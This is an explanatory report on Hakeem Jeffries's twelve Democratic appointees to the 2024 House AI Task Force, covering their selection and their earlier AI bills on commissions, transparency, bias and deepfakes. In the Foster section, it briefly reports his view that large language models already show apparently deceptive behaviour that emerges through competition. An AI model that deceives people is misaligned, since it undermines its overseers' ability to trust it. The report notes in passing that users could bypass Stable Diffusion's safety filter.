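# Hakeem Jeffries's Democratic appointees to the House AI Task Force of 2024

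## What was the House AI Task Force, and how did Jeffries fill its Democratic half?

The Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence was a temporary group of 24 members of the US House of Representatives. Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries announced the group on 20 February 2024 and named twelve members each. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was its chair, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was its co-chair. Its main product was a report on AI policy, published in December 2024.

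Jeffries, of New York, was the House minority leader, elected by House Democrats to lead the party with fewer seats. Republicans held a narrow majority, so the Speaker, who largely decides which bills come to a vote, was a Republican. A minority leader cannot schedule a vote or tell a committee chair what to take up. Much of his influence comes from appointments, and Jeffries had as many to make to the task force as the Speaker did.

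### A group without power over bills

The House's standing committees do most of the detailed work on laws. These are permanent panels that each have authority over certain subjects. The committees with authority over a particular bill are its committees of jurisdiction. They hold hearings on the bill, amend it and decide whether to send it to the full House. Each committee's chair comes from the majority party, and the minority's most senior member on the committee is called the ranking member.

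A task force of this kind can meet, question witnesses and recommend, but any bill that follows still has to pass through the committees. GZERO Media's *House launches bipartisan AI task force* reported at the time that the group would not write legislation. Obernolte told an audience in March 2024 that it was to produce a regulatory framework "that then we can hang various pieces of legislation on", according to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology. He said its purpose was "not education", since the AI Caucus, a voluntary group of interested members, already did that. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat and one of Jeffries's twelve, hoped for quicker results, which would depend on what committees and party leaders did with the group's advice. Shortly before the launch, MeriTalk reported, he had spoken of narrowing the 191 AI bills pending in Congress to the five or ten that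 could pass that year.

Johnson and Jeffries appointed the task force's members themselves. For committees, a party's steering committee nominates members, the whole party caucus votes on the nominations, and the House then approves them by resolution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rules Governing House Committee and Subcommittee Assignment Procedures*. The task force roster is therefore better evidence of Jeffries's own preferences than a committee list would be, though it doesn't show his reasons.

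### What came before it

The Senate had moved first. In June 2023 its majority leader, the New York Democrat Chuck Schumer, announced a framework for AI regulation, and that autumn he held a series of closed-door AI Insight Forums. Company executives, labour and civil rights advocates, and academics spoke at the forums, and an informal bipartisan group of senators was writing a report based on them when the House task force began, according to DLA Piper's *US House of Representatives launches AI Task Force* (2024).

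The House had done less than the Senate. Kevin McCarthy, Johnson's predecessor as Speaker, had set up AI learning sessions for members with Jeffries in 2023, Fox News reported. McCarthy also had an informal bipartisan working group on AI that included Beyer, according to the Falls Church News-Press' *Beyer Appointed To Bipartisan Task Force On Artificial Intelligence* (2024). McCarthy had talked about a formal task force, but it "never happened", Beyer recalled in Federal News Network's *New Congressional task force looks to make sure it's not left behind*. The House removed McCarthy as Speaker in October 2023, and TIME's *How a New Bipartisan Task Force Is Thinking About Artificial Intelligence* gave the turmoil around that vote as part of the reason the House lagged behind the Senate.

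By February 2024 members had introduced many AI bills, but none had reached a vote on the House floor. In January a fake robocall imitating President Biden's voice had urged people not to vote in New Hampshire's Democratic primary. Reuters' *US House forms AI task force as legislative push stalls* (2024) linked the robocall to the new attention on AI.

### The announcement of 20 February 2024

In a joint statement published by the Office of Speaker Mike Johnson (2024), the two leaders charged the group with exploring how the United States could keep its lead in AI innovation and considering "guardrails that may be appropriate" against current and emerging threats. "Guardrails" was the members' usual word for legal limits or duties placed on AI in general. The group was to write, in consultation with the committees of jurisdiction, a comprehensive report with guiding principles, recommendations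 and bipartisan policy proposals.

Johnson and Jeffries both said they wanted American leadership in AI and cooperation between the parties. They differed somewhat on regulation. Johnson said Congress should "carefully consider what guardrails may be needed", while Jeffries treated some rules as necessary, saying that "certain guardrails must be put in place to protect the American people." He did not say which guardrails he had in mind, and a press release is not a legislative programme. Jeffries also wanted ordinary Americans to share in AI's benefits "in an equitable manner", and wanted to stop "bad actors" from exploiting the technology.

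The difference between Obernolte's title and Lieu's is harder to interpret. The leaders wrote that the two would lead the group jointly, but listed Obernolte as chair and Lieu as co-chair without assigning them different powers. The senior title went to the majority party, as it does on House committees. Obernolte seems to have controlled at least who presented to the group. Beyer said in his Federal News Network interview that so many people wanted to present that Obernolte would have to be "judicious" in choosing among them.

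Obernolte had an unusual background for the job. He founded a video game company, FarSight Studios, at 20 and earned a master's degree in AI in 1997. He then served on a local airport board, as mayor of Big Bear Lake and in the California state assembly before winning his House seat in 2020, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Leader Obernolte to Steer Policy Push in Incoming Congress* (2025). He sat on both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat on the task force and one of the members furthest from him politically, told Bloomberg Government that he had created "a pretty collaborative environment". He did not run meetings by seniority or party, which mattered because two of the Democrats were in their first term.

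The leaders announced no date for a first meeting and no deadline, Courthouse News Service noted. Soon afterwards, in Fox News' *House artificial intelligence task force chair talks goals, risks for AI*, Obernolte promised a report by the end of the year, organised around "pillars" based on the members' concerns. Beyer said the first meetings were spent largely on asking each member for priorities, which were condensed into about twelve topics. Jeffries's choice of members therefore helped set the agenda.

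### The twelve Democrats

| Member | District | Main committee seats, February 2024 | Relevant training or office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ted Lieu (co-chair) | California 36 | Judiciary; Foreign Affairs | Computer science degree; vice chair of the House Democratic Caucus |
| Anna Eshoo | California 16 | Energy and Commerce | Co-chair of the AI Caucus; ranking member of the Health Subcommittee |
| Yvette Clarke | New York 9 | Energy and Commerce; Homeland Security | Chaired Homeland Security's cybersecurity subcommittee, 2021–22 |
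| Bill Foster | Illinois 11 | Financial Services | Physics PhD; chaired Financial Services' own AI task force, 2021–22 |
| Suzanne Bonamici | Oregon 1 | Science, Space, and Technology; Education and the Workforce | Former consumer protection lawyer at the Federal Trade Commission |
| Ami Bera | California 6 | Foreign Affairs; Intelligence | Physician; former chief medical officer of Sacramento County |
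| Don Beyer | Virginia 8 | Ways and Means; Joint Economic | Vice chair of the AI Caucus; part-time master's student in machine learning |
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | New York 14 | Oversight and Accountability; Natural Resources | Vice ranking member of Oversight |
| Haley Stevens | Michigan 11 | Science, Space, and Technology; Education and the Workforce | Ranking member of the Research and Technology Subcommittee |
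| Sara Jacobs | California 51 | Armed Services; Foreign Affairs | Vice chair of the New Democrat Coalition's AI group |
| Valerie Foushee | North Carolina 4 | Science, Space, and Technology; Transportation and Infrastructure | Ranking member of the Investigations and Oversight Subcommittee |
| Brittany Pettersen | Colorado 7 | Financial Services | Member of Financial Services' working group on AI |

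Three of the twelve came from the Science Committee, as Valerie Foushee's office announced the next day in *Three Democratic Science Committee Members Tapped for Bipartisan AI Taskforce* (2024). Foushee was already the ranking member of the Science subcommittee that Obernolte chaired. Energy and Commerce, which has authority over consumer protection and telecommunications, supplied only two of its 23 Democrats. None of the twelve sat on Appropriations, which sets annual spending. Four of the twelve were Californians.

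### How the leaders chose

Public evidence suggests two criteria for selection, a seat on a relevant committee and knowledge of AI, but the sources differ on whether members needed both. Johnson implied that everyone met both when he said the members "have AI expertise and represent the relevant committees of jurisdiction". Jeffries spoke more loosely of "a wide range of experience and expertise across the committees of jurisdiction". Beyer's announcement described a group drawn from those committees "as well as members with particular expertise in AI", which implies that either was enough. The law firm Pillsbury also understood the criteria as AI experience or a relevant seat.

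The Democratic half better fits the version in which members had either a relevant committee seat or their own background in AI. Beyer had spent eight years on the Science Committee but was no longer on it, and his seat on Ways and Means, which writes tax law, does little to explain his appointment. His studies and his AI bills explain it much better. Pettersen is closer to the opposite case. She was in her first term, and she brought a seat on Financial Services, a place in its AI working group and a bill on AI-powered bank scams.

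Beyer gave the most specific account of what the leaders wanted. He told Federal News Network that they sought people "who already had expressed a deep interest in artificial intelligence" and who had done a lot of reading, visiting and experimenting. His account is plausible and mostly fits the roster, but he was an appointee who did not choose the members, he was speaking of both parties' lists at once, and he did not explain how he knew. Interest is also a lower bar than training, and he conceded in the same answer that only "a handful of actual technologists" serve in Congress.

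Foster suggested that the mix of committees on the task force was partly deliberate, and hoped it would let the House make progress on questions that cross committee boundaries. He told TIME, "At one point, I counted there were seven committees in Congress" claiming some part of information technology. In his view, Congress really had no committee for it, because no members or staff worked on the subject full time.

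His count was offhand, but the problem is easy to confirm. On the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *118th Congress* page, two subcommittees list privacy and data security among their subjects. According to the Ripon Society's *Obernolte Bera Discuss Future of AI* (2025), Obernolte also said, after the report was finished, that he had been surprised by how widely AI regulation cut across committees, and he and Bera both hoped for a select committee, a separate panel devoted to the subject.

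Lieu was an obvious choice under either test. He was one of four members of Congress with a computer science degree, by MeriTalk's count, and he sat on the Judiciary subcommittee that handles the internet, as Fox News noted. He had already introduced several AI bills, including one to create a national AI commission with a purpose much like the task force's. As vice chair of the Democratic Caucus, he was also part of Jeffries's leadership team. TIME called Lieu and Obernolte "natural picks". Jeffries did not say how much Lieu's leadership post counted compared with his degree.

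There is no record of why Jeffries chose any of the other eleven either. His statement at the launch named Lieu and Obernolte but gave no reason for anyone's selection. FedScoop asked both leaders for comment for *House leaders announce new, bipartisan AI task force* but had received no answer by publication. When the report appeared ten months later, the Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024) repeated the line about key committees of jurisdiction without adding to it. It is not known whether members applied, whom else he considered, or whether he and Johnson compared lists beforehand.

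### Prominent Democrats left off the list

Several Democrats with a strong claim to a seat did not get one. Zoe Lofgren of California was ranking member of the Science Committee, and Frank Pallone of New Jersey held the same post on Energy and Commerce. Ro Khanna's California district includes part of Silicon Valley. No source explains why any of the three was not appointed.

The omission of Lofgren and Pallone fits a pattern. None of the Democratic ranking members named in the House resolution reproduced by BillSponsor, a site that tracks legislation, was among Jeffries's twelve appointees, and Johnson's twelve included no chair of a full standing committee. This may have been a rule, perhaps meant to keep the task force separate from the people who would later handle its proposals, but neither leader stated one. When Jeffries set up a Democratic commission on AI in December 2025, however,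 he made Lofgren and Pallone ex officio co-chairs because of their committee positions (Office of Zoe Lofgren, 2025).

Derek Kilmer of Washington is a more puzzling omission. The New Democrat Coalition, a group of centrist House Democrats, had formed an AI working group in August 2023 with Kilmer as chair and five vice chairs, according to its announcement, *New Dems Announce First Ever Artificial Intelligence Working Group* (2023). Jeffries appointed three of the vice chairs to the task force (Beyer, Jacobs and Stevens) but not Kilmer. Kilmer was about to retire from the House, but Jeffries appointed Eshoo, who was also retiring, according to the list of departing members in K&L Gates' *Guide to 119th Congress* (2025).

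## What had Lieu, Eshoo, Beyer and Foster said and proposed about AI before their appointment?

Among Jeffries's twelve appointees, Ted Lieu, Anna Eshoo, Don Beyer and Bill Foster had the longest records on AI systems themselves. Lieu, Eshoo and Beyer often cosponsored one another's AI bills, usually with Republicans, but none of those bills became law in that Congress. Foster had introduced less AI legislation, but he had programmed neural networks as a physicist and had chaired a smaller AI task force.

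### Ted Lieu

Lieu (2023) opened *I'm a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out*, a New York Times article of 23 January, with a paragraph about autonomous weapons roaming the streets, then disclosed that ChatGPT had written that paragraph. The harms he listed himself were more immediate. A Tesla had stopped suddenly in a San Francisco tunnel, apparently because its self-driving feature malfunctioned, and nine people were hurt in the resulting crash. Facial recognition used by police was less accurate for people with darker skin. He did not raise existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparable, permanent catastrophe.

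Lieu wanted a federal agency to regulate AI. He and his staff had spent more than two years on a single bill about police use of facial recognition, the Facial Recognition Act of 2022, and he argued that at that pace Congress could never write a law for each use of AI. He thought an agency could move faster, hire experts and reverse its own mistakes. He compared it to the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates drugs even though their effects on millions of different bodies are also hard to understand. But he conceded that Congress would not go from almost no regulation to an agency in one step, so he proposed a commission first.

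Three days later he introduced a measure that ChatGPT had drafted. The prompt, published in his office's release *Rep Lieu Introduces First Federal Legislation Ever Written by Artificial Intelligence* (2023), asked for a resolution "generally expressing support for Congress to focus on AI". The official text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Expressing support for Congress to focus on artificial intelligence* (2023), is H.Res. 66, a simple resolution, although MSNBC called it a bill. A simple resolution states the opinion of one chamber, does not go to the president and creates no law, so MeriTalk was correct to call the measure nonbinding. LegiScan's *US HR66* shows that it had no cosponsors and stayed in the Science Committee.

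The commission bill followed on 20 June 2023, with Eshoo and Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, as the other original sponsors. The *National AI Commission Act*, H.R. 4223 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023), would have created a 20-member commission, with each party filling ten seats. Members could have come from technology, civil society, industry and workforce, or government, but no one background could have held a majority. The commission would have had six months to produce an interim report and another six to recommend a "comprehensive, binding regulatory framework" that sorted AI uses by risk. A follow-up report would have been due a year later. Congress would not have had to adopt any of the recommendations. Federal agencies would have had to supply information, and if the commission could not get documents or testimony, it would have had to notify the relevant congressional committees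 and "appropriate investigative authorities".

Lieu gave two reasons for consulting experts before writing rules. In his office's *Reps Lieu, Buck, Eshoo and Sen Schatz Introduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill* (2023), he said that "there is much we as Members of Congress don’t know about AI". He also wanted the public to see what information the recommendations were based on. These reasons are slightly at odds with his article, in which he presented a lack of votes as the main obstacle to an agency and the commission's job as working out how to structure one. The bill left the need for an agency more open. Under it, the commission would recommend whatever government structures "may be needed" and study whether a body to oversee powerful general-purpose systems was feasible.

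That openness probably helped with endorsements, since a commission committed nobody to a rule. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, backed the bill as a way to understand AI before considering how to regulate it. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, backed it as a route to regulation and perhaps a new agency. The drawback was delay, since the main recommendations could have come more than 13 months after enactment, though the bill expressly left Congress free to legislate in the meantime. LegiScan's *US HB4223* lists six Democratic and five Republican sponsors and no action after the bill reached the Science Committee. The 2024 task force took on much of the same job, but with members of Congress instead of the outside experts Lieu had planned for.

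Lieu proposed limits on the use of AI in nuclear launches without waiting for experts. On 26 April 2023, he introduced the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (H.R. 2894) in the U.S. House of Representatives with Buck and Beyer. The bill would have barred federal spending on using autonomous weapons systems to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch, without "meaningful human control". Autonomous weapons systems are weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The bill defined meaningful human control as human control over the selection and engagement of targets and over the time, location and manner of use. The ban does not seem to cover AI that only advised a human commander.

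The Pentagon would have had to comply, but the bill had no penalties, so Congress could have enforced it only through its control of spending. It would have changed little in practice at first, because the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which the bill quotes, already promised to keep a human "in the loop". But a later administration can rewrite a policy more easily than a statute. LegiScan's *Bill Text* lists 21 Democratic and five Republican sponsors. The bill went no further than referral to the Armed Services and Foreign Affairs committees.

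Lieu's last major AI bill before his appointment came on 10 January 2024, with Beyer and two Republicans, Zach Nunn of Iowa and Marcus Molinaro of New York. It built on the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance for finding and reducing the risks of an AI system. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, had published the framework in 2023. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2024* (2024), H.R. 6936, would have made it compulsory for federal agencies in stages:

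1. NIST would have had a year to write guidelines for agencies, including standards that AI suppliers must attest to meeting before an agency could buy from them.
2. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, would have had another 180 days to require agencies to follow the framework and guidelines.
3. The council that writes federal purchasing rules would have had a further year to put matching requirements into them.

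On that timetable, the purchasing rules could have arrived two and a half years after enactment. Template contract language would also have required suppliers to give agencies enough access to data and models to test them. A company that refused to attest would have lost the sale, but the bill set no fines. It also exempted national security systems.

Beyer explained the strategy in a January 2024 FedScoop interview, *Leading AI-focused congressman on legislative prospects for the tech and the risks*. He said that imposing new standards on the whole private sector would be slow and difficult, while federal contracts offered an "easy trigger" and might persuade other companies to follow. President Biden's executive order on AI already directed agencies to use the framework, he said, but the next president could reverse it. Another weakness he saw in the plan was that NIST had "only two-and-a-half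 people" assigned to the work.

Senators Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, sponsored a companion bill in the Senate. Neither version had left committee by January 2025, according to LegiScan's *US HB6936* (2024). Lieu, Nunn and Beyer tried again on 14 May 2026 with H.R. 8819, the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

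### Anna Eshoo

Eshoo co-chaired the Congressional AI Caucus with Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican. Its vice chairs were Beyer and Obernolte, who is also a Republican.

Eshoo gave her sharpest warning in September 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The previous month, Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, in a form that anyone could download and run. Eshoo wrote to the White House's national security adviser and its science office to express "grave concerns". In the letter, which Vote Smart reproduces, she contrasted the release with OpenAI's DALL-E 2, which blocked many harmful requests. Stable Diffusion also had a filter, but users could get around it because they had the code. People had already used the model to make images of violently beaten Asian women and pornography depicting real people, and she thought they had probably made sexual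 images of children too.

Eshoo urged the White House to use any power it had against such releases and to look into export controls, which restrict sending sensitive goods and technical data abroad. She compared AI with nuclear material, which can be used to generate electricity or commit atrocities. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, responded with *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022). Export controls might have delayed the next model, but they could not recall one that people around the world had already downloaded.

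On 18 October 2022 she wrote to the same two offices about biology. She warned that models built to help discover drugs could easily be redirected to design new, lethal molecules, according to DataGuidance's *Congresswoman Eshoo sends letter to the NSA and OSTP on AI*. She later introduced a bill with Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, to make sure that Congress understood AI's threats to biosecurity. She said that AI could help "resurrect the history's worst pathogens", according to Vote Smart's *Reps. Eshoo, Crenshaw Introduce Bill to Address AI Threats on Biosecurity*. With Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, she also sponsored the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, on safety measures for making DNA to order. Foster shared her concern and said he hoped to work on such safeguards in the task force, according to Office of Rep. Julia Brownley's *Brownley Leads Bipartisan, Bicameral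 Effort to Establish Biosecurity Guardrails in DNA Research*.

Eshoo supported widening access to AI through a public research cloud. In the Stable Diffusion letter, she argued that such a cloud might reduce the incentive to release unsafe models by giving researchers another way to access the technology. She had already sponsored legislation for a roadmap to create one. Congress ordered a roadmap in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and the White House's *The Biden Administration Launches the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force* (2021) announced the group that would write it.

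Eshoo introduced the CREATE AI Act, H.R. 5077, on 28 July 2023 with the caucus's three other leaders, McCaul, Beyer and Obernolte. It would have made the National AI Research Resource permanent, giving researchers and students computing power, curated datasets, training and places to test AI systems, free or at low cost. *CREATE AI Act of 2023*, a fact sheet on the Senate version from Sen. Martin Heinrich's office, cited the tens of billions of dollars that companies like Google and Meta were investing each year. ExecutiveGov quoted Eshoo as saying that wider access would help keep American leadership in "frontier AI", the most capable systems.

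The bill would have placed duties only on the government. According to BillTrack50's summary, a steering subcommittee would have approved the resource's plans, and a programme office would have run it day to day and handled privacy and ethics checks. The lack of new obligations for AI companies may help explain why OpenAI, Google and IBM are among the endorsers listed in the House Science Committee's *H.R. 5077, the Create AI Act* (2023). The Center for AI Policy, an AI safety advocacy group, is also listed.

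This bill got further than any of the others. It had 69 sponsors, and the Science Committee approved it by voice vote on 11 September 2024, six weeks after a Senate committee approved the companion. Neither chamber passed it before the Congress ended. A pilot version of the resource had been running since January 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *CREATE AI Act of 2023*, but no law specifically authorized it. Obernolte and Beyer reintroduced the bill in March 2025, after Eshoo had retired. That June, Beyer was still waiting for a committee to take it up, according to Nextgov's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group's recs* (2025).

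### Don Beyer

Beyer was studying part-time for a master's in machine learning at George Mason University, in part to inform his work in Congress. In January 2024 he told FedScoop that he had classes on Mondays and Wednesdays and a Thursday lab that clashed with hearings. He was still learning the basics. His subject that semester was object-oriented programming, a standard way of organising code. "Don't ask me what that means," he said. But he used one of its concepts, "inheritance", in which one piece of software takes over the structure of another, to explain the AI supply chain.

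His main bill dealt with foundation models, large AI models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. He and Eshoo introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* (2023), H.R. 6881, on 22 December 2023. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, would have had nine months to write disclosure rules for companies that provide such models. It would also have decided what the companies must publish and what they need only send to the agency. The bill told the FTC to consider requiring:

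- the sources of the training data, including what copyright owners would need to enforce their rights, and whether the company collects and keeps data from people using the model
- the data's size and make-up, and how the company filtered and labelled it
- the model's intended purposes, known limitations, foreseen risks and past edits
- the company's efforts to follow NIST's framework or a similar standard
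- test results, including the model's precautions on risky subjects such as medicine, biological or chemical synthesis, cybersecurity, elections, lending and hiring
- the computing power used to train and run the model.

The rules would have covered services with more than 30,000 monthly users or 100,000 monthly outputs, which a popular chatbot would easily exceed. The FTC could have punished violations as it does unfair or deceptive business practices. Companies would have had to disclose how they built and tested their models, but not to make them more accurate or less biased.

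Beyer argued for the bill mostly on the grounds of algorithmic bias, in which an automated system gives systematically worse or unfair results for some groups of people. In Falls Church News-Press' *Beyer, Eshoo Introduce Landmark AI Regulation Bill* (2023), he gave the examples of rejected housing and loan applications and faulty medical decisions. The bill's definition of a foundation model fit those examples poorly, because it covered only models that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, economic security, or public health or safety. A model that treated tenants unfairly but posed no such risk might not have been covered. The list of disclosures was also weaker than it looked, because the FTC only had to "consider" each item.

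The Energy and Commerce Committee never acted on the 2023 bill. Beyer's new draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), addresses both weaknesses. It makes most of the disclosures mandatory, and it treats dangerous capability as one of several ways for a model to qualify, so a widely used model no longer has to be dangerous too. It also raises the user threshold to ten million a month. The draft exempts fully open-source models, whereas the 2023 bill had only told the FTC to consider separate terms for them, and Eshoo's 2022 letter had treated open release as the problem.

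Beyer disagreed with Lieu about creating a new regulator. He told FedScoop he was sceptical of "yet another federal bureaucracy", since NASA, the Defense Department and the Fish and Wildlife Service would need very different oversight. He thought an international body made more sense. When the interviewer suggested that leaving civil rights and bias to each agency might not be rigorous enough, he replied that he would "rather have 20 or 30 different efforts", some of which would fail and provide lessons for the others.

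Beyer's biggest short-term worry was job losses. He said he didn't know how real the existential risk was, but did not want "to be calmed down by people who don’t take the risk seriously". Sara Jacobs, another Jeffries appointee, viewed that risk differently. Beyer was also a lead cosponsor of the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, according to the Falls Church News-Press.

### Bill Foster

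Foster had worked with AI long before the others. He was a particle physicist for 24 years, and in his appointment statement, on his office's *Science and Technology* page, he said he "first programmed neural networks at Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory in the 1990s". Neural networks are programs that learn patterns from examples. Today's large language models are neural networks far larger than those of the 1990s.

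In May 2019 Maxine Waters, the California Democrat who then chaired the Financial Services Committee, created a task force on AI and made Foster its chair, as his office announced in *Foster Named Chair of Artificial Intelligence Task Force* (2019). He still held the post in 2021–22. The task force covered AI in finance, including, in large part, digital identity, or how people prove who they are online. In January 2020 he discussed the group's work on the Barefoot Innovation podcast, in *Congress' Physicist* (2020). One worry was fraudsters who used AI to imitate the voice of a victim's colleague, four years before the fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire.

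The conversation on bias in lending was unusually technical for a member of Congress. It covered whether lenders should be able to judge applicants by their behaviour, and whether the Gram–Schmidt process, a linear algebra procedure for removing the overlap between two sets of numbers, might help. Suppose u records a protected trait such as race, v records borrowers' spending habits, and both are measured as differences from their averages. The adjusted figure is v − (v·u / u·u)u, which has no correlation with u. The podcast's host acknowledged that the method is hard to apply. One reason is that it removes only straight-line relationships, so a complex model may still infer the trait from other data.

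Foster and his host also discussed whether government could publish a standard set of tests, perhaps as open-source software, that AI programmers would have to satisfy. But developers might build systems that pass the tests without behaving well elsewhere. Any AI testing regime has this problem, including the one in the Lieu–Beyer bill on federal purchasing.

Foster's comments on more advanced AI date from the days just after his appointment. In an interview with FedScoop, summarised in Potomac Officers Club's *Physicist Lawmaker*, he called artificial general intelligence, AI that could rival human abilities, a potential security threat. He said that large language models already showed behaviour "that looks like deceptive behavior". In his evolutionary explanation, AI systems compete, the ones that do well survive, and deception can help them do well without anyone intending it. His wording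 leaves open whether the models were deceiving anyone in the human sense, but his explanation doesn't depend on the answer. He also worried about how lawmakers would resist private companies' influence over the rules.

### What they shared, and what none had proposed

Most of this record concerns disclosure, NIST's standards and public research computing, though mainly for Lieu, Eshoo and Beyer. Foster was not an original sponsor of any of their bills discussed here, but his interest in standard tests is consistent with them. So is the DASHBOARD Act, which he introduced after his appointment. It would require social media platforms and similar companies to tell consumers and financial regulators what data they collect and how they profit from it.

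None of these bills would have required a private developer to obtain a licence or pass a government test before training or releasing a model for the general public. Lieu and Eshoo had come close to the idea. Lieu's model for an AI agency was the Food and Drug Administration, which approves new drugs before companies may sell them, but he left the AI agency's powers for his commission to work out. In a 2022 letter, Eshoo asked the White House to investigate export controls, which often work through licences and so could have led to a kind of licensing for openly released models. When she turned to legislation, she pursued transparency and research access instead.

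## What did the other eight Democrats bring, and where did the twelve disagree?

Most of the other eight appointees came to AI through a subject they already worked on. Yvette Clarke and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez came to it through civil rights. Suzanne Bonamici, Haley Stevens and Valerie Foushee stressed work, education and research. Brittany Pettersen focused on bank fraud, Ami Bera on medicine, and Sara Jacobs on defence and foreign affairs. Most also raised algorithmic bias or deepfakes, which are AI-generated or AI-altered audio, images or video that pass for a real person.

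### Civil rights: Clarke and Ocasio-Cortez

Clarke introduced the *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023*, H.R. 5628, in the House on 21 September 2023. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced a companion bill the same day. The bill covered companies that use automated systems in "critical decisions", such as who gets a job, a loan, a home, medical care or a place at a school, and on what terms.

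Rep. Yvette Clarke said in the announcement that lines of code should no longer be "exempt from our anti-discrimination laws" (Office of Rep. Yvette Clarke, 2023). That overstates the gap, because a lender that discriminates through software is still breaking those laws. Proving it is the harder problem, since a rejected applicant can rarely see how the software treated everyone else. The bill would have made companies collect that evidence themselves.

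It applied to companies with average annual receipts above $50 million, an equity value above $250 million, or identifying data on more than a million people, households or devices that they used for such systems. Much smaller suppliers were covered too if they sold decision software to those companies. The Senate text of the *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* sets out the impact assessment in detail. As far as possible, a company would have to:

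1. examine the process that the new system replaces, including its known failures, and explain why it needs the new one
2. consult employees and outside groups, such as advocates for the people affected, and record which of their recommendations it rejected and why
3. test the system's privacy and performance, both in trials and in real use, and compare results by race, sex, age, disability and other traits where it has the data
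4. document where the data came from, how well it represents the population and whether people consented to its use
5. check whether people receive notice of the system, can opt out of it and can contest its decisions
6. identify likely serious harms, try to remove or reduce them, and justify any that it leaves in place
7. send a summary to the FTC before deployment and again every year.

Under the bill, a lender that found its model wrongly rejected 20% of creditworthy women but only 10% of creditworthy men would have had to record the gap, try to narrow it, and give a compelling, non-discriminatory reason for whatever remained. But the bill set no figure above which a gap became illegal, and the full assessment would have stayed private. The public would have seen the FTC's annual report on general trends and an online repository listing each company's name, the kind of decision, the data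 sources where possible, and a link for contesting a result.

The FTC would have had two years to write the rules, which would have taken effect two years later, so companies might have had no duties for four years. The FTC could then have punished violations as unfair or deceptive practices, with 75 new staff to help. State attorneys general could also have enforced the law, according to *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals.

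The sponsors presented Clarke's bill as a moderate option. The *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023 Summary*, from the Office of Sen. Ron Wyden, contrasts it with plans for "entirely new agencies" and "burdensome licensing regimes". The bill was therefore closer to Beyer's preference for existing regulators than to Lieu's hope for a new one. ProPublica's *H.R.5628* lists 15 cosponsors, all Democrats, and no action after the bill reached a subcommittee. None of the other eleven task force Democrats was an original cosponsor, but that is weak evidence of disagreement, since members often support bills they have not cosponsored.

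Clarke had also written two bills on fakes. Her *REAL Political Advertisements Act*, introduced on 2 May 2023 with no cosponsors, would have required a clear disclaimer on political ads containing AI-generated images or video. That requirement would have covered a harmless AI-generated background but not a voice-only fake like the New Hampshire robocall. The bill would also have extended some election advertising rules to paid ads on the largest online platforms. In City & State's *Yvette Clarke sounds alarm about AI in political messaging* (2023), she called generative AI "neutral ground" because it could hurt either party.

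The *DEEPFAKES Accountability Act*, which Clarke introduced on 20 September 2023 with Glenn Ivey, a Maryland Democrat, did cover audio. Anyone who made a realistic, harmful fake of a person without consent, intending to put it online, would have had to label it. Knowingly omitting the label could have brought up to five years in prison if the maker also meant, for example, to humiliate someone sexually, commit fraud or interfere in an election. Other violations would have carried civil penalties of up to $150,000 per fake, and victims could have sued. The bill exempted parody that no reasonable person would mistake for reality. It also set a federal floor, leaving stricter state laws in force.

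Clarke had first proposed this bill in the 2019–20 Congress to help victims of deepfake pornography, according to her office. Labels seem a weak remedy for these victims because their right to sue depended on a missing or altered label. Someone who openly marked a sexual image as fake might have escaped the claim.

Ocasio-Cortez raised algorithmic bias within weeks of entering Congress, arguing in an interview with the writer Ta-Nehisi Coates on 21 January 2019 that facial recognition carries over the assumptions of the people who build it. Media Matters' *What The Daily Wire gets wrong (and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez gets right)* describes how a writer at The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, tried to ridicule her for it. Columbia Engineering's *Yes, algorithms can be biased. Here's why* quotes her as saying that "if you don't fix the bias, then you are just automating the bias", and judges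 her "basically right". Her claim that algorithms "always" have racial inequities went too far, because bias depends on a system's data and use, but a system that learns from biased decisions can repeat them.

She made a second argument at a House Oversight and Reform Committee hearing on 22 May 2019. According to the congressional transcript, she began with companies that scanned people's faces without their consent. She tied this to the constitutional right to privacy in *Roe v. Wade*, the abortion ruling, and argued that the principle protecting her womb from legislators should also protect people's faces from Facebook. She then asked about accuracy, and Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, answered that the technology worked best on white men.

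One witness, the Georgetown researcher Clare Garvie, disputed part of what she said, pointing out that most police systems searched driving licence or mugshot databases compiled by agencies, not technology companies. The Supreme Court's reversal of *Roe* in 2022 weakened the constitutional comparison. But the objection about consent doesn't depend on *Roe*, and better engineering can't resolve it. A system that recognised everyone equally well would be fairer in one respect but also more effective for surveillance.

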